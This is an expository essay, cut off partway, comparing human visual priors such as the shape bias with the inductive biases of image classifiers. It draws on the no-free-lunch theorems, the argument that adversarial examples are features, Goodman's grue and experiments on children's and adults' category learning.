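# Human visual priors and the priors of machine-learning classifiers

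## Why labelled pictures do not settle which rule to learn

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Programmers do not write the rule for choosing a label by hand, since nobody knows how to describe a cat's appearance in terms of pixels. Instead, they run a learning algorithm on examples that people have already labelled, and the algorithm produces a rule that fits them. A person looking at the same examples would expect the labels to refer to the animals, and would expect ears, snouts and body shape to matter more than the carpet underneath. These expectations about which visual properties decide an object's category are called human visual priors. Learning algorithms also favour some properties over others, but not necessarily the same ones as people.

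Vision scientists also use the word "prior" for an assumption that helps a viewer work out which surfaces and objects are in a scene. Sudderth's lecture slides on computer vision summarise Hermann von Helmholtz's idea of "unconscious inference", that the eye delivers incomplete measurements and a viewer has to combine them with prior assumptions to see anything useful. The standard example is the assumption that light comes from above, which makes a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom look like a bump, and the same disc upside down look like a dent. But someone who sees a scene perfectly well may still have to guess which part of it the word "cat" refers to, and the priors relevant to classifiers are the ones behind that guess.

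### From pixels to labels

A learning algorithm receives a photograph as an array of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a cat photograph made up of 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. None of these 1.44 million numbers marks where the cat ends and the background begins. If the camera moves slightly, all the pixels change, but a person still sees the same cat.

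The simplest classifiers turn these numbers into a score for each label by multiplying and adding. In a toy example from the same lecture, a picture has four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classifier multiplies these by the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 respectively, then adds the products and a constant of 1.1 to get a "cat" score of −96.8. A different set of weights gives a "dog" score of 437.9, so the classifier favours "dog" over "cat". Training means adjusting the weights until the scores agree with the labels people gave. A neural network chains many such steps, with a simple non-linear operation between them, and may have millions of weights or far more. A feature is any quantity computed from an image that a classifier can use, whether or not a person could see or name it. A cue is a kind of visual information that people can name, such as shape, texture, colour or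 background.

Researchers usually divide their labelled pictures into a training set, which the algorithm learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small images in ten categories, has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. A deliberately bad learner that Phillip Isola described in a 2024 MIT lecture shows why a test set is needed. His "filing cabinet" stores every training picture with its label, returns that label when given the identical picture again, and returns zero for everything else. It makes no errors on the training set but is useless on anything new. The ability to do well on pictures outside the training set is called generalisation.

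A good test score shows that a model generalises to pictures like those it was trained on, because the test pictures normally come from the same source. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of pictures. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then used to label cartoons. The drop in accuracy can be large. Slides from a University of Washington course give 2021 results for satellite images, with 55.7% accuracy on the Americas and 32.3% on Africa. In 2024, Sara Beery, teaching in the same MIT course as Isola, counted generalisation beyond the training distribution among the field's biggest open challenges.

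The textbook also describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients and collected blood from university students as the healthy comparison. The textbook's authors warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but that this would mean very little because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and physical activity. The samples labelled "sick" and "healthy" could about as well have been labelled "old" and "young".

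### Three cues and sixty-four rules

Many different rules can fit the same labelled pictures, as a small example shows. Suppose pictures differ only in whether they have pointed ears, a cat-like fur texture, and an indoor background. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "cat" or "dog" to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Now suppose that every cat in the training set has all three properties and every dog has none. The training set fixes the answer for two inputs and leaves the other six open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit it perfectly. They include "pointed ears mean cat", "cat-like fur means cat", "indoors means cat", and "cat if at least two of the three are present". Most of the 64 are odd rules that no person would think of, though on one view none of them is more natural than the rest.

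The training set leaves open whether an animal with pointed ears and a dog's coat, photographed outdoors, is a cat or a dog. Of the 64 rules that fit the training set, 32 give "cat" and 32 give "dog", and the same tie occurs for each of the other five open inputs. Another ten thousand pictures of indoor cats and outdoor dogs would not rule out any of the 64. Isola similarly points out that a training set with one cat, one dog and a great many copies of them lacks diversity.

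The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of properties. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied rules over seven yes/no properties, which give 128 inputs. They trained networks on 64 of these and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ rules, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit such a training set without error, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The problem is worse for photographs, because even very large collections are infinitesimally small compared with the space of all possible one-megapixel images, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes.

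### What chooses among the rules that fit

Since the examples leave a tie, something else has to break it. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias", which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in a survey by Gordon and desJardins, 1995). It is now usually called inductive bias, meaning anything other than the training data that makes a learner settle on one rule rather than another. Inductive bias is not a defect, because a learner without a useful one is roughly the filing cabinet.

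Inductive bias can come from design choices that don't look like assumptions. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, so the label depends on how the classifier measures similarity. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one with parts covered up, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. Measured pixel by pixel, all three are equally far from the original, but a person would hardly notice the shift and would certainly notice the covering. In neural networks, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), inductive bias comes from the architecture (the way the network connects its steps), the training algorithm, and changes that the designers make to the training data.

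A prior specifies how plausible a learner finds each possible rule before it has seen the data. Bayesian statisticians write their prior down, whereas a neural network contains no explicit prior, though its designers' choices can act as one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that any probability distribution over a network's weights induces a distribution over the rules that the network can compute. Mingard and colleagues measured this induced prior by setting the weights of an untrained network at random, recording which rule it computed, and repeating this 100 million times. The share of draws that produce a given rule is that rule's prior probability. The shares were very unequal, with a strong tilt towards simple rules.

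This prior matters because it seems to influence which rules training finds. Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary training arrived at rules about as often as Bayes' rule would predict from the prior, and they cite an earlier comparison with a similar result for many datasets and architectures. The match is approximate, and a prior measured this way is specific to an architecture and a method of drawing the starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that well-chosen starting weights reduced the differences between very dissimilar architectures, and in some cases removed them. "The prior of a neural network" is therefore best understood as a property of the whole system rather than of any one component.

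The no-free-lunch theorems show that even a clever learner cannot do without bias. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed in effect that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs if one averages over all possible labellings with equal weight, at least when an answer simply counts as right or wrong. In the three-cue example, if each of the 64 rules were equally likely to be true, every learner could expect to get three of the six open inputs right. The theorems do not prove that all algorithms do equally well on the problems people actually set.

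Researchers dispute how much follows from this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption, since it describes a world in which past examples carry no information about new ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that the actual world is different. They used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and a related image collection, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that he never advocated equal weighting and used it only as a tool. He argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is given, and that showing the world to be non-uniform does not show which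 algorithm is aligned with it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker statement that needs no averaging, namely that any procedure that works from data alone fails in some situation where another procedure succeeds.

The example of the cats and dogs requires only that weaker statement. Real labels have plenty of structure that a learner can exploit, but several structured rules may fit the same pictures. Rules based on ears, fur or background are about equally simple. Which one a learner should choose depends on what the labellers had in mind.

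### How much one picture can change

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate what different pictures do to a prior. The plausibility of a rule after seeing the data is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability of the observed labels if that rule were correct:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose a person gives the rule "ears" a prior weight of 0.90, "fur" 0.09 and "background" 0.01, while another learner gives the same rules weights of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Suppose also that the people labelling the pictures get 5% of the labels wrong by mistake.

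Both learners see a picture of an indoor cat with pointed ears and cat-like fur, labelled "cat". All three rules predict that label, so each assigns it a probability of 0.95. Multiplying every rule's weight by 0.95 leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, even after a thousand such pictures. The person still favours "ears" over "fur" by 10 to 1, and the other learner still favours "fur" over "ears" by 9 to 1. Both fit the evidence perfectly, and more pictures of this kind would not bring them closer to agreement.

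The next picture shows an animal with pointed ears and a dog's coat, outdoors, and is labelled "cat". Under "ears" this label has a probability of 0.95. Under "fur" it would have to be a labelling error, which has a probability of 0.05. The picture therefore multiplies the odds of "ears" over "fur" by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. For the person, the odds rise from 10:1 to 190:1. For the other learner, they rise from 1:9 to 19:9. The odds of "ears" over "background" rise by the same factor, since the label would also be an error under "background", but "background" starts so far ahead that it is still more probable than "ears" after one picture.

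| Learner and pictures seen | Ears | Fur | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after any number of ordinary pictures | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Person, after one outdoor cat with a dog's coat | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Other learner, after any number of ordinary pictures | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Other learner, after one outdoor cat with a dog's coat | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Other learner, after two | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
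| Other learner, after three | 0.986 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

Three well-chosen pictures change the odds between the rules, which a million ordinary ones could not do. If the same animal had been indoors, "ears" and "background" would both have predicted "cat", and the odds between them would have stayed at 1 to 90. Evidence can change the person's odds too. If the label had been "dog", the person's odds of 10 to 1 for "ears" over "fur" would have fallen to 10 to 19.

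In the example, both learners give zero weight to the other 61 rules that fit the ordinary pictures, and multiplying zero by 19 still gives zero. If the labellers meant "at least two of the three", no collection of pictures would lead either learner to that rule. Wilson therefore argues against inductive biases that exclude rules outright. He recommends giving every rule some weight and favouring some over others, so that a learner with the wrong preference can still recover if someone shows it pictures on which the rules disagree.

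## The argument that the human way is only one of many

Around 2019, Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues used the difference between human and machine priors to explain a well-known weakness of image classifiers. A change that a person barely notices in a photograph of a cat can make a good classifier label it "dog". A change computed for this purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. Mądry's group argued that the classifiers were using patterns that do help predict the labels, and that the errors look absurd only to someone who already knows what cats and dogs are. Most researchers had regarded the errors as defects that better training would eventually remove.

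### Tap and toc

In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a lecture for the Institute for Advanced Study, Mądry asks the audience to forget what they know about animals. People see dogs and cats in the training pictures, but to a learning algorithm the pictures and the class names are meaningless, so Mądry renames the classes "tap" and "toc". The only goal left is a high score on the test pictures. Someone in this position would look for anything that separates taps from tocs. If a faint speckle separated them, using it would not seem odd, and adding it to a toc would be a sensible way to make a tap.

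The blog post that accompanied the group's paper, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turns this into a story. The inhabitants of the planet Erm are blind, except that they can see pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which they sort into ten categories that mean nothing to them. The pictures and categories represent those of CIFAR-10. The aliens have names for the most predictive patterns, such as the "gab", which is a sign of category 4. They come across a human paper on adversarial perturbations, in which someone has added a gab to a "2" and still expects the answer "2". The aliens think the picture is now plainly a "4", and they wonder which other useful patterns humans fail to notice.

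The paper itself, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, makes the same point in one sentence: a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than other features that predict the label equally well. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several different rules separate the two classes equally well.
2. Training rewards a rule only for its accuracy.
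3. People favour the rule about ears and snouts because of what they bring to the task.
4. A learner that does not bring the same things therefore has no reason to favour the human rule.

The paper concludes that getting a classifier to rely on the same features as people requires building "human priors" into its training. Santurkar (2020) likewise argues, in the MIT tutorial *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, that classifiers are brittle largely because they solve the task quite differently from people.

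Ilyas and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the claim about accuracy. They take two classes and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, rescaled so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. How useful the feature is depends on the average of y · f(x), which is high if the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. In their simplified model, training chooses a weight w for each feature, and a constant b, to make the following quantity (the loss) small:

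loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ]

E stands for the average over pictures, and Σ for the sum over features. Suppose that pointed ears and some faint pattern of pixels both have a usefulness of 0.6. A weight of 0.5 on either one lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and nothing in the formula distinguishes between the two.

### Telling cats from dogs by colour and texture

A rule that doesn't use ears or snouts has worked fairly well on real photographs of cats and dogs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a CAPTCHA of the same name, developed by Microsoft researchers. A CAPTCHA is a test that lets people into a website and keeps programs out. Asirra shows a visitor twelve photographs from Petfinder, a site for homeless pets, and asks which ones are cats. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. The designers expected programs to fail unless machine vision made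 a major advance.

*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) describes a program that correctly classified 82.7% of pictures of cats and dogs, although none of its features represented an ear or a snout and it did not try to separate the animal from the background. The program recorded which colours occurred in each part of a picture and how closely any spot in it resembled each of a large set of tiny texture patches. Support-vector machines, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points, then used these measurements to learn to distinguish cats from dogs.

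A program has to classify all twelve pictures correctly to pass. With 82.7% accuracy per picture, it would pass about 10% of the time, in line with the 10.3% that Golle reports. The earlier estimate for machine-vision attacks was 0.2%, which corresponds to 60% accuracy per picture. SRI's catalogue entry for Golle's conference paper gives the accuracy as 80.6%, but Golle's own page and the preprint both give 82.7%.

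So a rival to the human rule exists, but it is less accurate. In *Cats and Dogs*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues later tested a rule that uses only the shape of the face. They built one detector for cat faces and one for dog faces. Each had a template for the whole head, joined by imaginary springs to eight templates for smaller parts. A simple classifier then compared the two detectors' scores. This rule reached 92.9% on the Asirra pictures. On the researchers' own collection of pet photographs it reached 94.2%, while rules based on the look of small patches, mainly fur, scored between 82.6% and 87.8%, depending on how much information the program had about the position of the head and body.

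If these were the only rules available, training for accuracy would lead a classifier to use the face, as a person would. But face and fur together scored about 95%, slightly more than the face alone, so training would favor using both. This suggests restating the claim about rival rules: even where the human cue is the best single cue, other features may add to it, and nothing in training for accuracy favors leaving them out.

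The comparison also somewhat favors the face, because people had drawn a box around the head in each training photograph. In that sense, the researchers had already supplied part of a human prior. The percentages measure how much information these programs could extract from each cue, which may be much less than the cue contains. Ilyas and colleagues found that patterns too faint for people to see were enough, on their own, for a neural network to classify ordinary pictures far better than chance.

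### Where the labels come from

Renaming the classes "tap" and "toc" removes the words but doesn't change the labelling, which was done by people who knew what a cat was. Each label is therefore a small piece of evidence about the human concept. Mądry's group accepts something close to this. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) remark in passing that deep networks "distill" a good decision boundary from human annotators.

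People also influence which pictures a learner gets. Parkhi and colleagues discarded photographs that were poorly lit or showed the pet off centre or wearing clothes, and their annotators corrected owners' mistaken breed labels. A learning algorithm trained on the remaining photographs is more likely to learn a rule about animals than one trained on random snapshots from people's homes.

This answers the argument only in part. The labels can convey the human concept only where the pictures separate it from its rivals, and a training set of indoor cats and outdoor dogs never separates cat versus dog from indoors versus outdoors. Large photograph collections are much better because they will include plenty of outdoor cats. They rule out crude rivals, but they cannot rule out a pattern that accompanies cats nearly everywhere in the collection. People's priors settle the cases that the labels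 leave open, so the claim about people still holds, but those priors settle fewer cases than the tap-and-toc story suggests.

### Equally valid for what?

Mądry calls the human and the non-human rule "equally valid classification methods" on the slide that states the conclusion. That is true if validity means accuracy on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. But two rules that are equally accurate on those pictures can differ widely on others, as in two studies he quotes in the same lecture. In one, neural networks could detect where an X-ray had been taken and adjusted their predictions accordingly. In the other, an algorithm was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Both patterns were predictive in the data used, but the ruler rule is not valid in any sense that matters to patients, because putting a ruler next to a harmless mole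 would make the algorithm more likely to call it malignant.

The Asirra results hint at the same difference. Parkhi and colleagues trained their face rule on one collection of photographs and tested it on another, and its accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point. Golle trained and tested on Asirra pictures, so his 82.7% accuracy does not show how well colour and texture would work on other photographs.

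People also decide what counts as a right answer on new kinds of pictures. If the task is to label any picture of a cat as a person would, including a cartoon or a cat in a jumper, the human rule is correct by definition and other rules are approximations to it. The human rule is not correct by definition if the task is only to predict the remaining labels in a fixed collection. Classifiers are usually trained on the second task, but most users want something closer to the first. Mądry seems to agree, since he ends by asking what the right notion of generalisation is and which features people want their models to use.

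### What "no reason" leaves out

Mądry gave several versions of the lecture, and in most of them he concludes that models have no reason to favour the human rule. In *Adversarial Robustness*, he concludes instead that there is no reason to expect models to use it. The first claim is about justification, and the steps above support it reasonably well, because accuracy alone does not single out the human rule. The second is a prediction about what training will produce, and knowing what training rewards is not enough to establish it.

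The prediction also depends on inductive bias, which determines which rule a model learns when several fit the training pictures equally well. The simplified model above leaves this out, because all its features are available from the start and it only has to weight them. A real network has to build its features during training, and some may be easier to build than others. Engstrom and colleagues concede that not every model will necessarily learn a useful feature in the data, and that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

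The argument allows for classifiers to have biases that resemble human ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, who wrote about the subject in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) and in a shorter journal article, describes one source of resemblance. The architecture of convolutional networks, long the standard design for image classifiers, was inspired by the anatomy of the mammalian visual system. Studies that Buckner cites suggest that these networks and monkeys extract the same kinds of features at comparable stages of processing. The human and machine ways of classifying may also overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the small patterns that perturbations exploit are typically entangled with larger ones that people find easier to interpret.

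Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether networks share the human preference. Mądry presents some in *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, and the concluding slide also lists findings by other groups, including that networks depend too much on texture and that they can learn from fine detail alone. These are stronger evidence for the prediction than the tap-and-toc story, which describes a learner without any preferences and so cannot show which preferences a particular network has.

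### Grue emeralds

Philosophy has an older, related argument. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Given some future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t. Skillful Reasoning's *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction* explains that the two inferences have the same logical form, so their form cannot make one reasonable and the other silly.

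Goodman answered the objection that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not by inventing a second word, "bleen". A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists another reply among the usual ones, that grue is an unnatural property. This seems right, but it needs a test of naturalness that does not simply repeat people's preferences.

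Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that this does not solve the problem either. W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that the preference comes from evolution rather than historical accident. On this view, human perception evolved to pick out the properties that had helped people's ancestors survive, which gives people some grounds for trusting it. Buckner adds that Quine expected mature sciences to gradually drop this inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever predicted best.

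Entrenchment and evolution explain why people favour some properties, but neither explanation applies to a program that did not evolve and has never used the word "green". In this respect Goodman's riddle supports Mądry. The case of cats and dogs is also harder to dismiss than the case of the emeralds. Grue is a contrived property, and a modest preference for rules that are simple when stated in ordinary terms excludes it. A rule about fur is not contrived, so the replies that exclude grue would allow it along with a rule about ears, and would not determine whether the word "cat" refers to the ears or the fur.

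### Ugly ducklings

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which says that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things have the same number of properties in common. A duckling is then as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. A learner therefore cannot avoid having preferences by grouping together the things that have the most properties in common.

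Given n distinguishable things, if every subset of them counts as a property, there are 2ⁿ properties. Two things share a property when both are in the subset. Each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out, so any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In the three-cue example, which has eight possible pictures, any two pictures share 64 of the 256 properties.

The usual reply is that nobody counts all properties equally. If we count only the three basic ones, an indoor cat resembles an outdoor cat in two respects and an outdoor dog in none, which fits common sense. But this result depends on which properties are treated as basic. The table adds two alternative properties, where "match" means that both things are of the kind typical of cats in the training set, or both of the kind typical of dogs.

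| Picture | Pointed ears | Cat-like fur | Indoors | Ears and fur match | Ears and background match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor cat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outdoor cat | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Outdoor dog | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Someone could instead describe each picture by its ears and the two "match" columns. This description contains the same information, because the fur and the background can be worked out from it. But now the indoor cat shares two of its three properties with the outdoor cat and two with the outdoor dog. The two descriptions are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", since each can be used to define the other's terms.

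The theorem means that similarity requires a weighting of properties, and that the weighting has to come from somewhere. It does not make all groupings equally good, just as the no-free-lunch theorems do not make all algorithms equally good. In people, some of the weighting is built into their eyes and brains. For a network that starts from pixel values, "pointed ear" takes a much longer and more complicated construction than "brownish in the upper left corner".

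### Real patterns or artefacts

The argument so far assumes that the non-human rule is about something in the pictures. Buckner asks whether this is always true. Critics had suspected that the strange features in classifiers were accumulated noise, while Ilyas and colleagues held that they were real patterns in the data. Buckner suggests that some could instead be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph.

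One of Buckner's examples comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps abruptly from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never eliminates it. The overshoot reliably marks the place of the jump, but its height is misleading because the signal never had that value. Buckner notes that the overshoot might help to pick out the phases of the beat in a heart recording, but that using it to set the voltage of a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

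A feature of this kind could pass every accuracy test and still be a poor example of another way of seeing cats, because it would partly reflect how the network processes pictures. But a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, and Buckner points out that a bird's plumage may have striking contrasts that people cannot see. He also admits that artefacts are hard to separate from real patterns, since whether something counts as an artefact can depend on what the user wants to know.

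To tell them apart, Buckner suggests applying many different methods to the same data and seeing which features recur. By that standard, some evidence favours real patterns, because Ilyas and colleagues got their results even when the network they trained had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features. This is not conclusive, because different architectures may share processing steps. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool a classifier without reflecting any property of the data, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such cases exist alongside their own.

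*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) traces the weakness to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily perturbations fooled the model, and training the model to resist perturbations changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, the paper reports only the effect of such training on superposition. If the explanation holds for large networks, part of their seemingly alien way of recognising cats may be a side effect of having fewer dimensions than features.

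## What people assume when they learn a visual category

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar wooden object, roughly U-shaped, and told them it was a "dax". They then asked which other objects were daxes. The children chose by shape, and so did adults. A child who hears a new word for one object is in much the same position as a learning algorithm with a single labelled picture, since the word could refer to the object's shape, size, material or something else.

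### New names for new objects

Scientific American describes the test, which used seven other objects. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had the dax's size and texture but a different shape. The researcher held up one object and asked "is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which one was a dax. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, says the children were two and three years old, and that both children and adults extended the name to objects of the same shape, whatever their size or texture. The children showed no such consistent preference when nobody used a name and they only had to judge which objects were alike.

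Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias, a term that machine-learning researchers later borrowed for a score of their own. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues (2019) concede in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the first experiment's sample and statistics would not meet today's standards. But *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a robust overall effect. Its 2024 version notes, however, that most of the evidence comes from English-speaking children.

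The preference for shape usually appears around the second birthday. In some studies it kept growing into adulthood, while in others five-year-olds and adults showed it less than three-year-olds did. According to Kucker and colleagues, the number of words a child can say predicts the preference more accurately than age does. *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (2004) followed eight children from about 17 months, when each could say fewer than 25 nouns, and tested them every three weeks. Their attention to shape correlated with a change in how fast they learned new nouns.

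A training experiment helps settle whether name learning or the shape preference comes first, which a correlation cannot do. For seven weeks, 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects from categories that were well organised by shape, and heard the objects' names. Afterwards they were more likely than untrained children to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, and they had learned more object names outside the laboratory. So learning names can produce the shape preference, which then seems to help children learn more names.

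Children also take time to learn to recognise things by shape alone. Augustine, Smith and Jones (2011) describe experiments with detailed examples of familiar objects and caricatures that kept only a sparse outline of their geometry. The younger children recognised only the detailed examples. The ability to recognise the caricatures developed within about six months, and here too vocabulary predicted it better than age did. Before that, according to Kucker and colleagues, children rely heavily on distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill, a car's wheels or a cat's whiskers.

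### Where shape is not enough

People apply the preference for shape to solid objects but not to non-solid substances. In experiments from an MIT thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, two-year-olds learned new words for both. They applied an object's name to another thing of the same shape, even if its colour and material were different. They applied a substance's name to more of the same stuff, whatever its shape. People therefore first decide what sort of thing they are looking at, and this affects which properties they expect to matter.

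For animals, texture matters as well as shape. When experimenters make an invented object look vaguely alive by giving it eyes or shoes, English-speaking three-year-olds extend its name only to objects that resemble it in several ways, including shape and texture. Two-year-olds learning English still go by shape, but those learning Japanese already use both. Kucker and colleagues connect this difference to Japanese grammar, which regularly distinguishes animate beings from objects.

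So a person who learns the word "cat" probably expects fur, as well as ears, to help identify cats. The earlier example, in which a person gave "ears" ten times the weight of "fur", was a simplification.

### Cats and dogs at four months

Infants separate cats from dogs long before they know either word. In 1993 Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed photographs of the animals to infants aged three to four months. Infants that young get bored with familiar things and look longer at something that seems new. After a series of different cats, the infants looked longer at a new dog than at a new cat, so they had formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. After a series of dogs, they did not look longer at a new cat, so their category of dogs included cats.

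When Quinn and Eimas later hid parts of the animals, the infants could still tell cats from dogs by the heads alone, but not by the bodies alone. The success of Parkhi and colleagues' face rule suggests that the head is a sensible part of the picture to use.

The asymmetry may come from the photographs rather than from a peculiarity of infant minds. French, Mareschal, Mermillod and Quinn argued in 2004 that dogs vary more than cats, so that the measurements of most cats fall within the range for dogs. A cat is therefore less unusual to someone who has seen only dogs than a dog is to someone who has seen only cats. A small neural network that learned from measurements of the pictures, without any labels, showed the same asymmetry. When the researchers selected pictures in which the cats varied more than the dogs, the asymmetry reversed, both in the network and in a new group of infants.

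These infants needed no knowledge of animals to form their categories, and a simple network given the same measurements formed similar ones. This is evidence against the idea that every category resembling a human one requires a specifically human prior. But the researchers chose the measurements for the network, whereas the infants had to find the useful parts of the picture themselves. Looking times also show only which pictures seem new to an infant, not what the infant would take a word to mean.

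### Adults who ignore the better cue

All these experiments leave open whether people would still choose shape if another cue were more reliable. When shape and colour predict a category equally well, choosing shape only breaks a tie. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) reports a stricter test, in which adults and neural networks learned categories that another cue predicted more reliably than shape did.

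Their images were made-up figures on a white background, each made of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five horizontal or vertical segments. The segments fitted together differently in each of the five categories, and the researchers counted this as the figure's shape. Every category also had a second cue. This was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place in one experiment, the colour of one segment in another, the average size of the patches in a third, and the colour of the whole figure in a fourth. Twenty-five people took part in each version. They saw an image for one second, chose a category, and then learned whether they had been right. There were 300 training images, with tests in between.

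The test used four kinds of image to separate the cues. The first kind paired shape and second cue as in training, the second combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another, the third had only the shape, and the fourth had only the second cue, with the segments scattered at random. Someone who goes by shape will do well on the first three kinds and fall to chance, 20%, on the fourth.

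When shape and another cue both always predicted the category, adults scored between 20% and 24% on images with only the other cue, for three of the four cues tested (patch, segment and size). The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, so that shape predicted the category in 80% of them and the other cue in all of them. Adults' scores on those three cues stayed at chance, between 18% and 24%. The networks, by contrast, leaned towards the non-shape cue from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively once it was the better predictor.

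When the colour of the whole figure was exactly as reliable as shape, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone used both, and no one switched between them during the experiment.

| Second cue | Adults, when shape was less reliable | Adults' accuracy with no shape at all | Adults told what to look for |
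|---|---|---|---|
| Place and colour of one patch | ignored it | 17% (chance) | still at chance |
| Colour of one segment | ignored it | 21% (chance) | still at chance |
| Average patch size | ignored it | 52% | above chance |
| Colour of the whole figure | 18 of 25 relied on it | 99% | not tested |

The last two columns come from follow-up experiments with ten people in each group. The images had no consistent shape, so shape could not compete with the other cue. The networks learned all four cues. The adults learned overall colour almost at once and patch size more slowly, but they never learned the patch or segment cues, even when the researchers explained the cue, showed two examples, allowed three seconds per image and offered a larger bonus.

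Poor eyesight does not explain this. In a pilot study, people saw a highlighted patch and then a blank screen, before clicking on the same place in a second image. They typically missed the centre by only a quarter of the patch's width.

A strong prior for shape doesn't explain it on its own either. In the experiments with the less reliable shape, about 60 of the 300 training images had no shape to go by. Someone who uses only shape has to guess on these, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.2. A rule based on the other cue, with a 5% allowance for errors, gives it 0.95. By Bayes' rule, each such image multiplies the odds in favour of the other cue by 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, and sixty of them multiply the odds by more than 10⁴⁰. Hardly any prior preference for shape would outweigh that much evidence. The adults must have either never considered the other rule or been unable to keep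 track of the evidence for it.

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner with no preference between the cues would do. It estimates how common each value of a feature is within a category by counting:

P(value | category) = (times seen + 1) / (all observations of that feature + number of possible values)

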